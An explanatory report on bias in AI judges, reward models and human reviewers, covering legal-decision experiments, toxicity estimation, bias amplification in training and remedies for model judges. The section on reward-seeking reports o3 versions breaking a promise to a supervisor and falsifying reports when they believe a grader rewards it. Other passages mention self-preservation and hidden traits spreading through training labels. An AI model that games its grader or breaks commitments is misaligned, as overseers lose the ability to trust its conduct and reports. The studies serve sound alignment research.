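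Sympathy did affect some models. Llama 4 Scout was more lenient to the sympathetic defendant at both settings and GPT-4.1 was more lenient at one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher to him at one. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues because it had to work from a summary of the trial judgment, which was too long for it. But the details about the defendant's character were in the facts and briefs, which GPT-4o received in full, so the summary is unlikely to be the explanation and the models probably just differ.

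### A car accident and a cap on damages

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a case more ordinary for an American judge than a war-crimes appeal. Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism*.

In Klerman and Spamann's experiment, a woman is badly hurt in a car that her friend was driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap, and the judge must decide which state's law applies. The accident happened in one of these states and both people lived in the other. A judge in Wyoming must apply the law of the place where the accident happened. A judge in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state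 where both people lived. Lawyers call the Wyoming test a rule and the South Dakota test a standard, because the standard gives the judge more discretion. The researchers also made either the driver or the injured woman more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges chose it 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Sympathy had no significant effect on either.

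The 52% figure makes the judges look worse than they were. About four-fifths of them decided the case under the South Dakota standard, which Posner and Saran doubt has only one right answer. Under that standard, judges consider where the injury happened and where the parties' relationship was centred, as well as where they lived. One judge applied Kansas law because the accident, the medical treatment and the car rental had all been in Kansas, which is at least arguable. The Wyoming rule leaves no room for such arguments, and judges followed it about 77% of the time when its four versions are weighted equally, compared with 45% for the South Dakota standard. GPT-5 still did better than the judges under the Wyoming rule, but only about 13 judges received it.

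The judges also tended to err against applying the cap, using it in 31% of cases when the law called for it in 46%. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard, which gave judges more freedom. This looks like reluctance to deny a badly injured person full compensation. GPT-4o and two Llama models, but not GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, showed a similar tendency, perhaps because their training text contained the same objection to caps.

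Greater consistency didn't always make a model's decisions more legally correct. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the shared home state whichever court the case was in, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. It scored 50%, slightly below the judges, but its errors came entirely from bias, without the scatter that made the judges' decisions look random.

### Bias or discretion

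If the law is the standard, a judge who goes easier on a remorseful defendant is biased. Horvat's appeal depended on what a statute means, and joining a reconciliation commission years later cannot change its meaning. *Heart Versus Head* (2015), an article on judges' emotions, points out that judicial oaths require judges to set aside their feelings about the people before them. On this view, GPT-4o decided as the oath requires. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* calls sympathy "bias". The judges' silence about their sympathy is a further problem, because a losing party can't answer an argument that nobody has stated.

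The same reasoning applies outside the laboratory. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran note that many New York bail judges considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime, although the law allowed them to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date. Someone who wants judges to apply the law as written could say that these judges were overruling the legislature.

The opposing argument is that a judge who never bends a rule may be a worse judge, because legislators can't foresee every dispute and legal systems rely on judges to stop rules from producing absurd or cruel results. The damages cap is the best example. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, a year or two after the judges in the experiment were reluctant to apply one. Those judges arguably anticipated the change in the law. The Volokh Conspiracy,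 a legal blog, quotes Justice William Brennan's view that a judge's passionate responses are "not only an inevitable but a desirable part of the judicial process".

Posner also argues that, because GPT-4o decided the appeal much as the law students did, anyone who thinks it a better judge than experienced federal judges should prefer the students too. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He thinks models learn the "official story" of law, in which judges only apply rules, because that is what judicial opinions and textbooks contain. Judges rarely write down the real motives for their decisions, so a model can't learn them.

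The comparison with students proves less than Posner suggests. Students might make poor judges because they know less law and have never run a trial, yet still be less swayed by a defendant's character. The experiment doesn't show whether experience teaches judges when mercy is wise or just makes them more comfortable following a hunch.

Discretion is also much easier to defend for the damages cap than for the war-crimes appeal. A judge can say publicly that a cap cheats the victim, and others can argue about it. A judge who favours Horvat needs to explain why Horvat's later conduct is relevant to what a statute means. Posner and Saran mention one possible reason, that remorse might suggest he never had a guilty state of mind, but no judge gave it. So the model looks less biased on sympathy, but on caps the answer depends on whether the standard is the written law or a just result.

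The evidence that sympathy biases judges is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't bias GPT-4o. The effect in judges comes from a handful of decisions, and Klerman and Spamann found no evidence of one in twice as many judges. Other experiments did find an effect. In one example, judges were more willing to cancel credit-card debt that had paid for a sick relative's care than debt that had paid for a spring-break trip. The size of the human bias therefore seems to vary with the case, and two cases are too few to show how much of it a model would remove.

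Judges exercise discretion according to different philosophies, and appeals and appointments give the public some influence over which ones prevail. A single model can't easily reproduce this, because a court system that used it everywhere would apply the same view in every case. Posner and Saran suggest limiting AI judges to low-stakes disputes that rules can settle mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results.

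### Sympathy for victims and respect for prestige

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested whether five models rate people's moral character higher because they are victims, and whether prestige affects the models' verdicts. In one story, a student lends her iPad to a classmate. In a second version, the classmate breaks it. The student didn't cause the damage, so her moral character should get the same rating in both versions. People rate the victim half a point higher on a nine-point scale, and all five models showed a difference at least that large.

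| What changes in the story | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| The student is a victim of minor harm | Character rated 0.5 points higher | 0.5 to 1.9 points higher |
| A sexual assault victim had at first consented to intimacy | Character rated 0.9 points lower | No change (two models) |
| The company sued for discrimination is prestigious | Pays 3 times as much | Pays 1.6 to 3 times as much |
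| The embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | Sentence 0.67 years longer | 0.27 years shorter to 1.07 years longer |
| The expert witness comes from a state university, not the Ivy League | Death sentence 1.5 points likelier on a ten-point scale | 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier |

Taken at face value, the results show that the models' judgments reflect more sympathy for victims than people's do, and less deference to an expert's credentials. But the comparison is loose, because Liu took the human figures from earlier studies that used different stories. The figure for companies comes from an analysis of real cases, in which prestigious firms may differ from others in more than prestige. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that only fairly realistic experiments, particularly with real judges, are likely to help us understand real courts,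 but Liu's human figures come mostly from jurors and experimental volunteers.

The models' figures are also uncertain. Each is an average of about ten answers, and some models refused to answer the questions about assault. The two models that rated both assault victims gave each 9 out of 9. They may have had no prejudice against the woman who first consented, or the scale's upper limit may have hidden a difference. Ratings of how likely a death sentence was ranged from 3 to 9 on the same ten-point scale, so the effect of credentials was small compared with the noise.

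Liu's result for victims is compatible with the war-crimes experiment. Liu asked the models to rate a person's character, while Posner and Saran asked for a ruling on a point of law, and a model can rate someone's character highly and still apply the law against them.

### Moderators and the views of a group

Online platforms decide what is acceptable far more often than courts decide cases. In 2023, OpenAI promised that GPT-4 would apply a moderation policy more consistently than people do, meaning with less noise. A model could do that and still misread the policy the same way every time, much as GPT-4.1 did with the Wyoming rule. Such a bias might resemble that of older toxicity classifiers, which were harsher on African American English.

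Amin and colleagues, whose error formula for panels appeared at the start, measured errors against the opinion of a group of readers. On average, about 54 women and 54 men gave their own ratings of each of 120 online comments. The share of each group who called a comment toxic or very toxic was the correct answer for that group. Other people, who hadn't seen these ratings, then guessed what percentage of women or men would find the comment toxic. Language models answered the same question. The researchers later added non-binary people, but with only about 15 direct ratings per comment.

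Three GPT models estimated how many members of a group would call a comment toxic, and their errors were smaller than those of individual people for all three groups. Some of this came from lower variance, but the models were also less biased. People consistently guessed too low, while the models came closer on average and some guessed slightly too high. The bias figures are averages over all the comments, so a model that guessed too high on some and too low on others could still look unbiased.

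A single model estimate of women's views was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings, but an average of so few ratings is imprecise. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's yes-or-no rating is 40 or 60 points off that percentage, and the average of four ratings is typically about 24 points off. A model that estimates the percentage directly can therefore beat a few ratings without being very accurate. With more than about five raters, asking women is better, so the result matters most to developers who label each comment only once or a few times, which is common.

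People did worse when they guessed the views of a group they didn't belong to, especially when women guessed men's. Amin and colleagues explain this with two errors that tend to push the guess in the same direction. A man guessing women's reactions might think mainly of women who are hard to offend and also apply his own tolerance for insults. If each error lowers his guess by 10 points, he is 20 points too low. The formula squares the error, so the result is four times what either mistake would cause alone. The researchers suggest that a model's errors are less likely to push in the same direction because they come from separate stages of training. They didn't measure the two errors separately, so this remains a hypothesis.

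A comparison of models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions shows that this training makes their estimates steadier. In one 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, it cut the variance of the estimates to about a thirtieth but increased the average bias from about 1 percentage point to 10. A 14-billion-parameter model from Mistral changed in the same way. The trained models were still more accurate when they gave a single estimate, because the estimates had varied so much before training, but averaging many estimates won't remove the bias that training added.

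### Why reasoning made some estimates worse

The models' estimates of how many people would call a comment toxic were often less accurate when the models reasoned before answering. Amin and colleagues read a sample of this reasoning and found that the models had instead worked out whether the comment met the definition of toxicity.

One comment included "MEN ARE TRASH". Qwen3 32B estimated that 42% of non-binary people would find the comment toxic, reasoning that they are not men and so the insult wasn't aimed at them. The actual figure was 89%. Most non-binary raters evidently objected to the hostility regardless of its target.

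This kind of reasoning lowered the Qwen models' estimates, so whether it helped depended on a model's initial estimate. Non-binary raters found the comments toxic 63% of the time on average. Qwen3 8B had estimated 79% without reasoning, so lowering its estimate made it more accurate. Qwen3 32B had estimated 61%, which was almost right, and reasoning made it less accurate.

The models behaved similarly in the court cases, where they kept to the written rule even when the researchers asked for something else. This may not be a fault in a moderator, since a platform that wants its policy enforced needs someone to judge whether a comment breaks the policy, not how many readers would dislike it. Reasoning is harmful in the toxicity ratings because the standard there is the group's opinion.

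### Where members of the group remain better

A model that gave every group the same sensible estimate could make small errors on average, even if it had no information about any particular group. Amin and colleagues therefore tested whether models and people could predict which comments two groups would disagree about. For each comment, they compared the predicted difference between the groups with the actual one.

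People guessing their own group's views predicted the differences between women and men with a correlation of 0.27. The best model reached 0.34, which is not significantly better. For the differences between men and non-binary people, human guessers reached 0.31, while several large models, including GPT-5.1 set to reason at length, scored below 0.08. GPT-5.1 did about as well as people only when it reasoned less. Neither people nor models could predict the differences between women and non-binary people, but those two groups hardly disagreed.

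A second dataset, in which more than 100 people each rated chatbot conversations for safety, gives a similar result. All 16 models predicted ratings less accurately as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated black and Latino women. Narrower groups also contain fewer raters, so some of the extra error may come from the ratings used as the standard rather than from the models. Narrower groups weren't always harder to predict, since several models predicted the views of young men without higher education better than those of young people in general. The dataset doesn't include people's guesses about each group's ratings, so it can't show whether people would have found the narrow groups any easier to predict.

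Amin and colleagues recommend asking a group's members directly when the group is small or close-knit, or when its members have a right to take part in the decision. These people are often the hardest to recruit. The researchers recruited 97 non-binary people for the toxicity experiment but still had less than a third as many ratings per comment from them as from either women or men.

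## How a judge's bias grows and spreads

A judge's verdict is often only a step towards another decision. Developers train new models on a judge's labels, and recruiters look at a program's recommendations before choosing whom to interview. The bias that affects people in the end can therefore be larger or smaller than a test of the judge would find.

### From a slight preference to a strong one

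Collecting more labels reduces the effect of noise on a reward model but doesn't remove bias. Suppose raters don't care about length and choose at random between two equally good answers, one long and one short. In 100 comparisons, the share won by long answers will typically be about 5 points away from 50%. A reward model that learns from a 55% share gives long answers a score advantage of 0.20. With 10,000 comparisons, the typical error falls to half a point and the advantage to 0.02. But if raters really do pick the longer answer 60% of the time, the advantage is 0.41, as calculated earlier from the Bradley-Terry formula, and more labels only make that estimate more precise.

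Training a language model on the scores then enlarges any advantage that remains. The formula that Christian and colleagues used to compare Llama with Gemma gives the ideal result:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

As before, β is the strength of the reward relative to the penalty for drifting. Dividing the formula for long answers by the formula for short ones gives

new odds = old odds × exp(β × reward gap)

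A gap of 0.41 is the natural logarithm of 1.5, the raters' 60-to-40 odds. Training therefore multiplies the model's old odds by 1.5 to the power β. If the model gave long and short answers equally often before training and β is 5, its new odds of giving a long answer are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so 88% of its answers will be long.

| β | Random choices, 100 labels | Random choices, 10,000 labels | Raters pick the longer answer 60% of the time |
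|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% long | 50.5% long | 60% long |
| 5 | 73% long | 52.5% long | 88% long |
| 10 | 88% long | 55% long | 98% long |

With β at 1, the trained model matches the raters' preference exactly, and a higher β amplifies that preference. The result also depends on how the original model behaved. A model that already wrote long answers 70% of the time would write them 95% of the time with β at 5.

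The calculation assumes that training finds the best possible compromise between reward and penalty, which real training only approximates. It also treats length as the only difference between answers and gives every long answer the same bonus, but in practice length comes with other features that can strengthen or cancel its effect. Published values of β are hard to compare because reward models use different scales and many papers use β for the size of the penalty, which is 1/β here.

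### Measured growth

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) measured this kind of growth in a model built for the purpose. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the model tended to write either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers used the best and worst of each four as a preference pair. The share of the model's answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% before training on these pairs to 100% after reinforcement learning. Generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward score raised the share from 20% to 60%.

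When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But good answers usually contained the word, so in 41% of the preference pairs only the winner mentioned AI, while in 0.1% only the loser did. The labels didn't show whether an answer had won for its quality or its vocabulary. The reward model learned to favour both quality and the word "AI", and scored the version with "AI" higher in 77% of new pairs with similar content.

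Human raters would not have prevented this. When Hahm and colleagues asked people to label answers in the same way, the winning answer alone mentioned AI in 36% of pairs, and the losing answer alone did in 1.3%. Nine other biases also grew under the 16-answer method, including sexist claims, praise for Coca-Cola and a tendency towards self-preservation. Bias didn't grow when biased and unbiased answers were equally good. Since the researchers built the link between quality and bias into the model, the experiment doesn't show how strong such links are in ordinary models.

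Noise can also make a bias grow. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65% of new arrays as more sad.

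To find out why, the researchers trained the network on two artificial sets of labels, each with 53% marked "more sad". When the labels were otherwise correct, the network's bias was 3 points, the same as in the labels. When the labels were otherwise random, the network called every array "more sad". Random labels contain no information about the faces, so the best prediction is always the more common label. People's answers were right only 63% of the time, so their accuracy fell between that of the two artificial sets.

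Noise therefore averages out when a program estimates a score or a percentage, but not always when it has to pick one answer. If the labels contain little information about a case, a slight overall lean in them can decide its answer. People didn't respond to the same labels this way. Another 50 participants studied the first group's answers before judging new arrays, and they chose "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly different from 53%.

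### Traits that labels carry without showing them

In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, readers could have noticed how often the answers mentioned AI. But a judge can also pass on a preference that readers would not find in the training text. Earlier research had shown that a model trained on number sequences written by another model can pick up that model's favourite animal. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a biased judge could pass on a preference through its labels alone, without writing the training text.

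A neutral model, the student, wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. The judge was a second copy of the same model. The researchers calculated how likely the judge would be to write each list, once under an ordinary instruction and once under one saying that it loved cats. The list whose likelihood rose most under the cat instruction became the preferred answer, and the list whose likelihood rose least became the rejected one. The researchers trained one student on these labels and another on the reversed labels, then asked both to choose a favourite animal in 50 multiple-choice questions.

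With the training method that worked best for cats and lions, the student with the normal labels gave cats a higher probability than the other student did on 82% of questions. The figure was 96% when the judge's animal was the lion, but 52%, about chance, when it was the panda. Magistrali and colleagues write that the effect strengthens over repeated rounds of training. It did when students imitated the preferred lists, but when they learned from preferred and rejected lists together, the effect was weaker in the second round for all three animals. The results were also weak and inconsistent when the judge picked between two lists by giving an answer, as model judges usually do, and for cats the preference moved in the wrong direction.

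*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used a training method closer to current practice. The student writes eight lists for each prompt, and the judge scores each one. Training then makes lists that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The study covered two small student models, two ways of giving the judge a favourite animal (an instruction or extra training), two kinds of list (invented words or numbers) and six pairs of animals. The researchers dropped two of the 48 combinations because the student broke the format rules too often.

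In each combination, Kim and Choi compared students whose judges had different favourite animals, such as sloths and lemurs. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that in 17 of the 46 remaining combinations, the students moved towards their judges' animals by more than chance would explain. The shifts were small. In their example, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed between the students by a factor of 1.07. If one student were evenly split between the animals, the other would favour one of them by about 52 to 48. Kim and Choi also sampled full answers in twelve combinations. The choice of animal shifted in two, but neither shift was significant after correction.

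The lists contained traces of the judge's animal that a reader would not recognise. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with the animal's name. In the number lists, naming an animal in the instruction made the judge favour larger or smaller numbers, and the effect was mostly the same when the instruction said that the judge hated the animal. To confirm that the scores carried the preference, the researchers rewarded both students with the average of the two judges' scores. The transfer disappeared in both combinations where they tried this, although training changed the students as much as before.

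Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 combinations when the judge came from the other model family. They also found none in 16 tests with larger judges, half of which came from the student's own family. These judges' scores depended on the animal too, but they gave higher scores to different lists, and those lists didn't push the student's preference in the same direction.

Less harmless preferences can also spread. In another 12 combinations, the judge was told that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, while the student still wrote only meaningless words or numbers. By the end of training, the student's description of its own manner had shifted towards the judge's in four combinations and away from it in two. The clearest shift was towards harshness. When students chose between two descriptions of themselves, any shift towards the judge's preference was at most one percentage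 point.

These results matter for developers who use a model to judge a closely related model, because checking the training text for a bias would not rule out its transfer. They don't show that models in use have picked up strong hidden traits this way. The students were small, the text was meaningless, and the main experiments scored it by how likely the judge was to write it, not by a rubric for helpfulness or accuracy. In real answers, differences in quality might outweigh a hidden preference, or longer texts might give it more ways to show. Neither study tests this. If transfer depends on the judge and student being nearly the same model, human raters are unlikely to pass on traits this way, and replacing them with a model would add a source of bias.

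### Learning to please the grader

Training can also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. According to these, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while its leadership demands honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows which of the two the model follows:

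grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader rewards it and leadership opposes it − rate when leadership wants it and the grader rewards the opposite

The documents had to describe the grader as wanting something different from another party, because in early trials that described only one party's wishes, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

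| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also used beliefs about harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, models sided with the grader more as training went on, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Models' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents. But of the four main coding tests, two showed the increase strongly and two gave mixed results.

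To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of the four tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The model they started from already leaned that way, so the growth of the gap during o3's training is better evidence than its size in any single version.

Sometimes the model's motive appears in its reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a late version of the model that is asked for a random odd number and also given stray data about a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should please the grader and answers 4.

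A judge that scores long answers higher trains a model to write longer ones. A reward-seeking model could also start following a judge's other preferences as soon as it learned about them, even if training had never rewarded them. In the study's experiments, the model's beliefs about its grader came from invented documents that described an automatic grader. A model trained on human ratings might learn to please its raters in the same way, but the study doesn't compare human raters with automatic graders.

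### People who learn from a biased machine

People can also pick up a machine's bias. Glickman and Sharot had a new group of 50 people judge the arrays of faces alongside the network that classified 65% of the arrays as sad. On each of 300 trials, participants answered first, then saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer on 33% of the trials where the network's differed.

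Their first answers also changed. They called 49.9% of arrays sad before working with the network, 56.3% while working with it, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for each array, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying it. Another group worked with answers from people instead of the network and showed no significant change (50.6% before and 51.5% during). A new network trained on the first group's answers would start from labels with twice the original bias.

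Part of the difference came from the network's answers, which were more biased than people's, and part came from how participants viewed machines. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, participants switched their own answers in 17% of disagreements. When the researchers presented people's answers as an AI's, participants switched in 32%, almost the same rate as for the real network.

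Another experiment shows that people, like reward models, absorb bias more readily than noise. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, alongside three simple algorithms. One was always correct, one overestimated by 25 points on average, and one was just as inaccurate as the second but erred in both directions. Over 30 trials with the biased algorithm, people's estimates averaged 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 before they worked with any algorithm. In a longer follow-up, they averaged 5 points too high. The noisy algorithm had no significant effect on their bias. The accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5.

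Glickman and Sharot found that the accurate algorithm and the biased one influenced participants equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. People who can't tell that a machine has influenced them have little reason to correct for it.

The effect extends to social judgements. The image generator Stable Diffusion showed white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. In an experiment with 100 people, those who looked at these pictures became more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six people was a financial manager. Those who looked at abstract patterns did not.

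### Reviewers of biased hiring recommendations

In hiring, people usually review a program's recommendations before anyone acts on them. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether this review removes racial bias. They recruited 575 people online in the United States and analysed 1,526 screening tasks completed by 528 of them. In each task, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male applicants to interview. Four applicants were equally qualified, two of them white and two non-white. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, so a participant who avoided him had to choose two applicants from one group and one from the other.

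The researchers generated the AI recommendations themselves. The moderate bias towards white applicants for high-status jobs matched what they had measured in three real language models. For comparison, they also generated recommendations with the bias reversed. The table shows the results for these high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager.

| AI recommendations | AI favoured white applicants | People favoured white applicants |
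|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Only white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Only non-white applicants | 0% | 9% |

People showed no racial preference for these jobs without a biased recommendation, but when the AI was moderately biased, they reproduced its bias almost exactly. They departed from the AI significantly only when it recommended just one group, and then by only 9 or 10 points, compared with 14 or 15 points for low-status jobs. Hiring experience made no clear difference, and people who called the recommendations poor still followed them in some conditions.

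The human baseline in this experiment is very favourable. Employers in the correspondence experiments preferred white names, but these participants had no jobs to fill. They also read résumés that named the applicant's racial or ethnic organisations, so some may have guessed that the study was about race. If real recruiters are already biased, a biased program could strengthen or counteract their bias.

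The task also made the AI's bias hard to notice. Each participant saw only one moderately biased and one severely biased set of recommendations. From a single shortlist, nobody can tell whether a program prefers white applicants or has found two good applicants who happen to be white. The four suitable applicants were equally good, so using the AI's advice to break the tie was reasonable. Recruiters who had seen hundreds of shortlists might notice the pattern, but the experiment can't show how many would.

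Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a commentary on the experiment, concludes that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short because people can't adequately spot and correct an AI's bias. The evidence supports this for reviewers who see one case at a time. Aylin Caliskan, who worked on the experiment, says in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that the scientists who build these systems also need to reduce the systems' biases.

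### When a human check removes a bias

In the dot experiment, participants chose how much weight to give their own estimate, w, with the rest going to the algorithm. If w doesn't vary with the case, the bias of the combined estimate is

joint bias = w × person's bias + (1 − w) × machine's bias

If a person who overestimates by 0.6 points gives equal weight to their own estimate and that of an algorithm that overestimates by 25, the joint bias is 12.8 points. That is about half the algorithm's bias and about twenty times the person's. If the person's own bias then rises to 5 points, as in the longer follow-up, the joint bias rises to 15.

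Checking a machine's answers therefore removes most of its bias only if reviewers rely mainly on their own less biased judgement, or if they are biased in the opposite direction. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer prevents direct copying, but the participants who judged faces decided first and still learned the network's bias over 300 trials.

Reviewers are in a stronger position when they have information the machine lacks. That seems to be how a tenth of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues outperformed the algorithm. Wilson and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had only the résumés and the AI's assessments of them.

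A reviewer who ignores a machine may replace its bias with another. Kentucky's judges, for example, left a wider racial gap than they would have if they had always followed the bail recommendations. But when many employers buy from one vendor and their recruiters follow its models, an applicant whom the models repeatedly reject may be turned down by a different recruiter each time.

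## Testing and correcting a machine overseer

Mullainathan's case for machine overseers depends on a machine's bias being easier to find than a person's, and on people then being able to remove it, as researchers largely did with the health program. Researchers have found biases in language models much more easily than they have removed them.

### Changing one feature at a time

A researcher can give a model the same case twice with one feature changed, and do this thousands of times, as Gao and colleagues did with the names on job applications. The main weakness is that somebody has to think of the feature first. Changing features one at a time can also miss biases that depend on a combination. If a model marks women down only when their résumés show a career gap, changing the names on résumés without gaps won't reveal the bias. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 20 single changes but more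 than a million combinations.

Another approach looks for patterns in existing judgements. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) used 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, where researchers had already chosen the better answer in each pair. Four open models then judged the same pairs in both orders. A regression estimated how each feature of an answer affected its chance of winning, with the other measured features held constant.

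People slightly preferred answers with more varied sources and fewer citations. An increase of one standard deviation in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with people and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the models. The same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points with people and by 12.8 points with Skywork, a model trained to judge. The models couldn't open the cited sources to check them.

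Such a regression can cover several features at once, but the researchers still have to choose which ones to measure. It also can't rule out that answers with varied citations are better in some unmeasured way. The researchers could then use matched pairs to test the features that look suspicious.

Two of the four models also strongly preferred longer answers, while people showed no clear preference. Hou and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt to counter this, but at least 97% of each model's verdicts stayed the same.

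### Remedies for model judges

*Judging the Judges* compared a plain prompt with eight more elaborate methods on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The table covers the study's four main methods. One has the judge compare the answers in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ. Another has the judge score five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. A third has it reason step by step before deciding, and the fourth combines the other three.

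The study used 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, where the standard is human preference, and 200 from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The percentages are averages over the five models, calculated from the study's results.

| Method | Requests per verdict | Agreement with people (MT-Bench) | Correct choices (LLMBar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 | 63.5% | 75.5% |
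| Both orders | 2 | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Five criteria | 1 | 64.5% | 74.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 65.7% | 80.1% |
| All three combined | 2 | 68.2% | 70.9% |

The combined method did best on MT-Bench but did worse than a plain prompt on LLMBar. The rule about ties explains much of this difference. People called 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons ties, so a judge can match them more often by calling more ties. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so a tie is always wrong.

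Some of the improvement on MT-Bench may come from calling more ties rather than from reducing bias. Under the combined method, Gemini 2.5 Flash called ties in 16% of comparisons instead of 4%, and its agreement with people rose by 7.5 points. But Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.5 points while calling half as many ties, so ties can't explain all of the improvement. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed.

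Reducing one bias sometimes increased another. The study gave the judges pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted with headings and lists and the other in plain prose. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it chose the formatted version minus the share in which it chose the plain one. Reasoning step by step lowered this score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on a similar scale for length, it moved GPT-4o from almost neutral (−0.04) to a clear preference for padded answers (0.26). None of the methods reduced the preference for length in every model.

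A preference for formatting might be reasonable if formatted text is easier to read. To check this, two people, one of them the study's author, chose between formatted and plain versions of 30 texts. They picked the formatted version 57% of the time. GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time, and the other four models picked it 73% to 97% of the time. The lowest of those four rates, 73% for Llama 3.3, understates its preference, because Llama called nearly a quarter of the pairs ties, which the two people never did, and chose plain text only 3% of the time.

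Two readers are too few to represent people in general, and these two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. In the larger experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models favoured structured answers about as much as people did. It therefore remains uncertain whether models amplify this human preference, and the answer may vary from model to model.

### How many votes a panel has

Developers also try to reduce bias by asking several models and taking a majority vote. Voting doesn't change a bias that the models share, as the error formula from Amin and colleagues showed, but it does reduce scatter.

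The formula puts the scatter left after averaging *k* judges at γV + (1 − γ)V/k, which equals V(1 + (k − 1)γ)/k. Here V is the variance of one judge's verdicts and γ is the correlation between two judges' errors. If the judges' errors were unrelated, *n* judges would leave a scatter of V/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would do as well as the panel, called the effective number of votes:

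n = k / (1 + (k − 1)γ)

Nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.44 are equivalent to about two independent judges, since 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) is about 2. Adding judges brings this number closer to 1/0.44, or about 2.3, so even a hundred would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

The 0.44 figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench. Kohli also gave the models three sets of language problems that 100 people had labelled, and took the majority label as correct. In one set, the models had to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors on that set correlated at 0.39, so the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Judges with the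 same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

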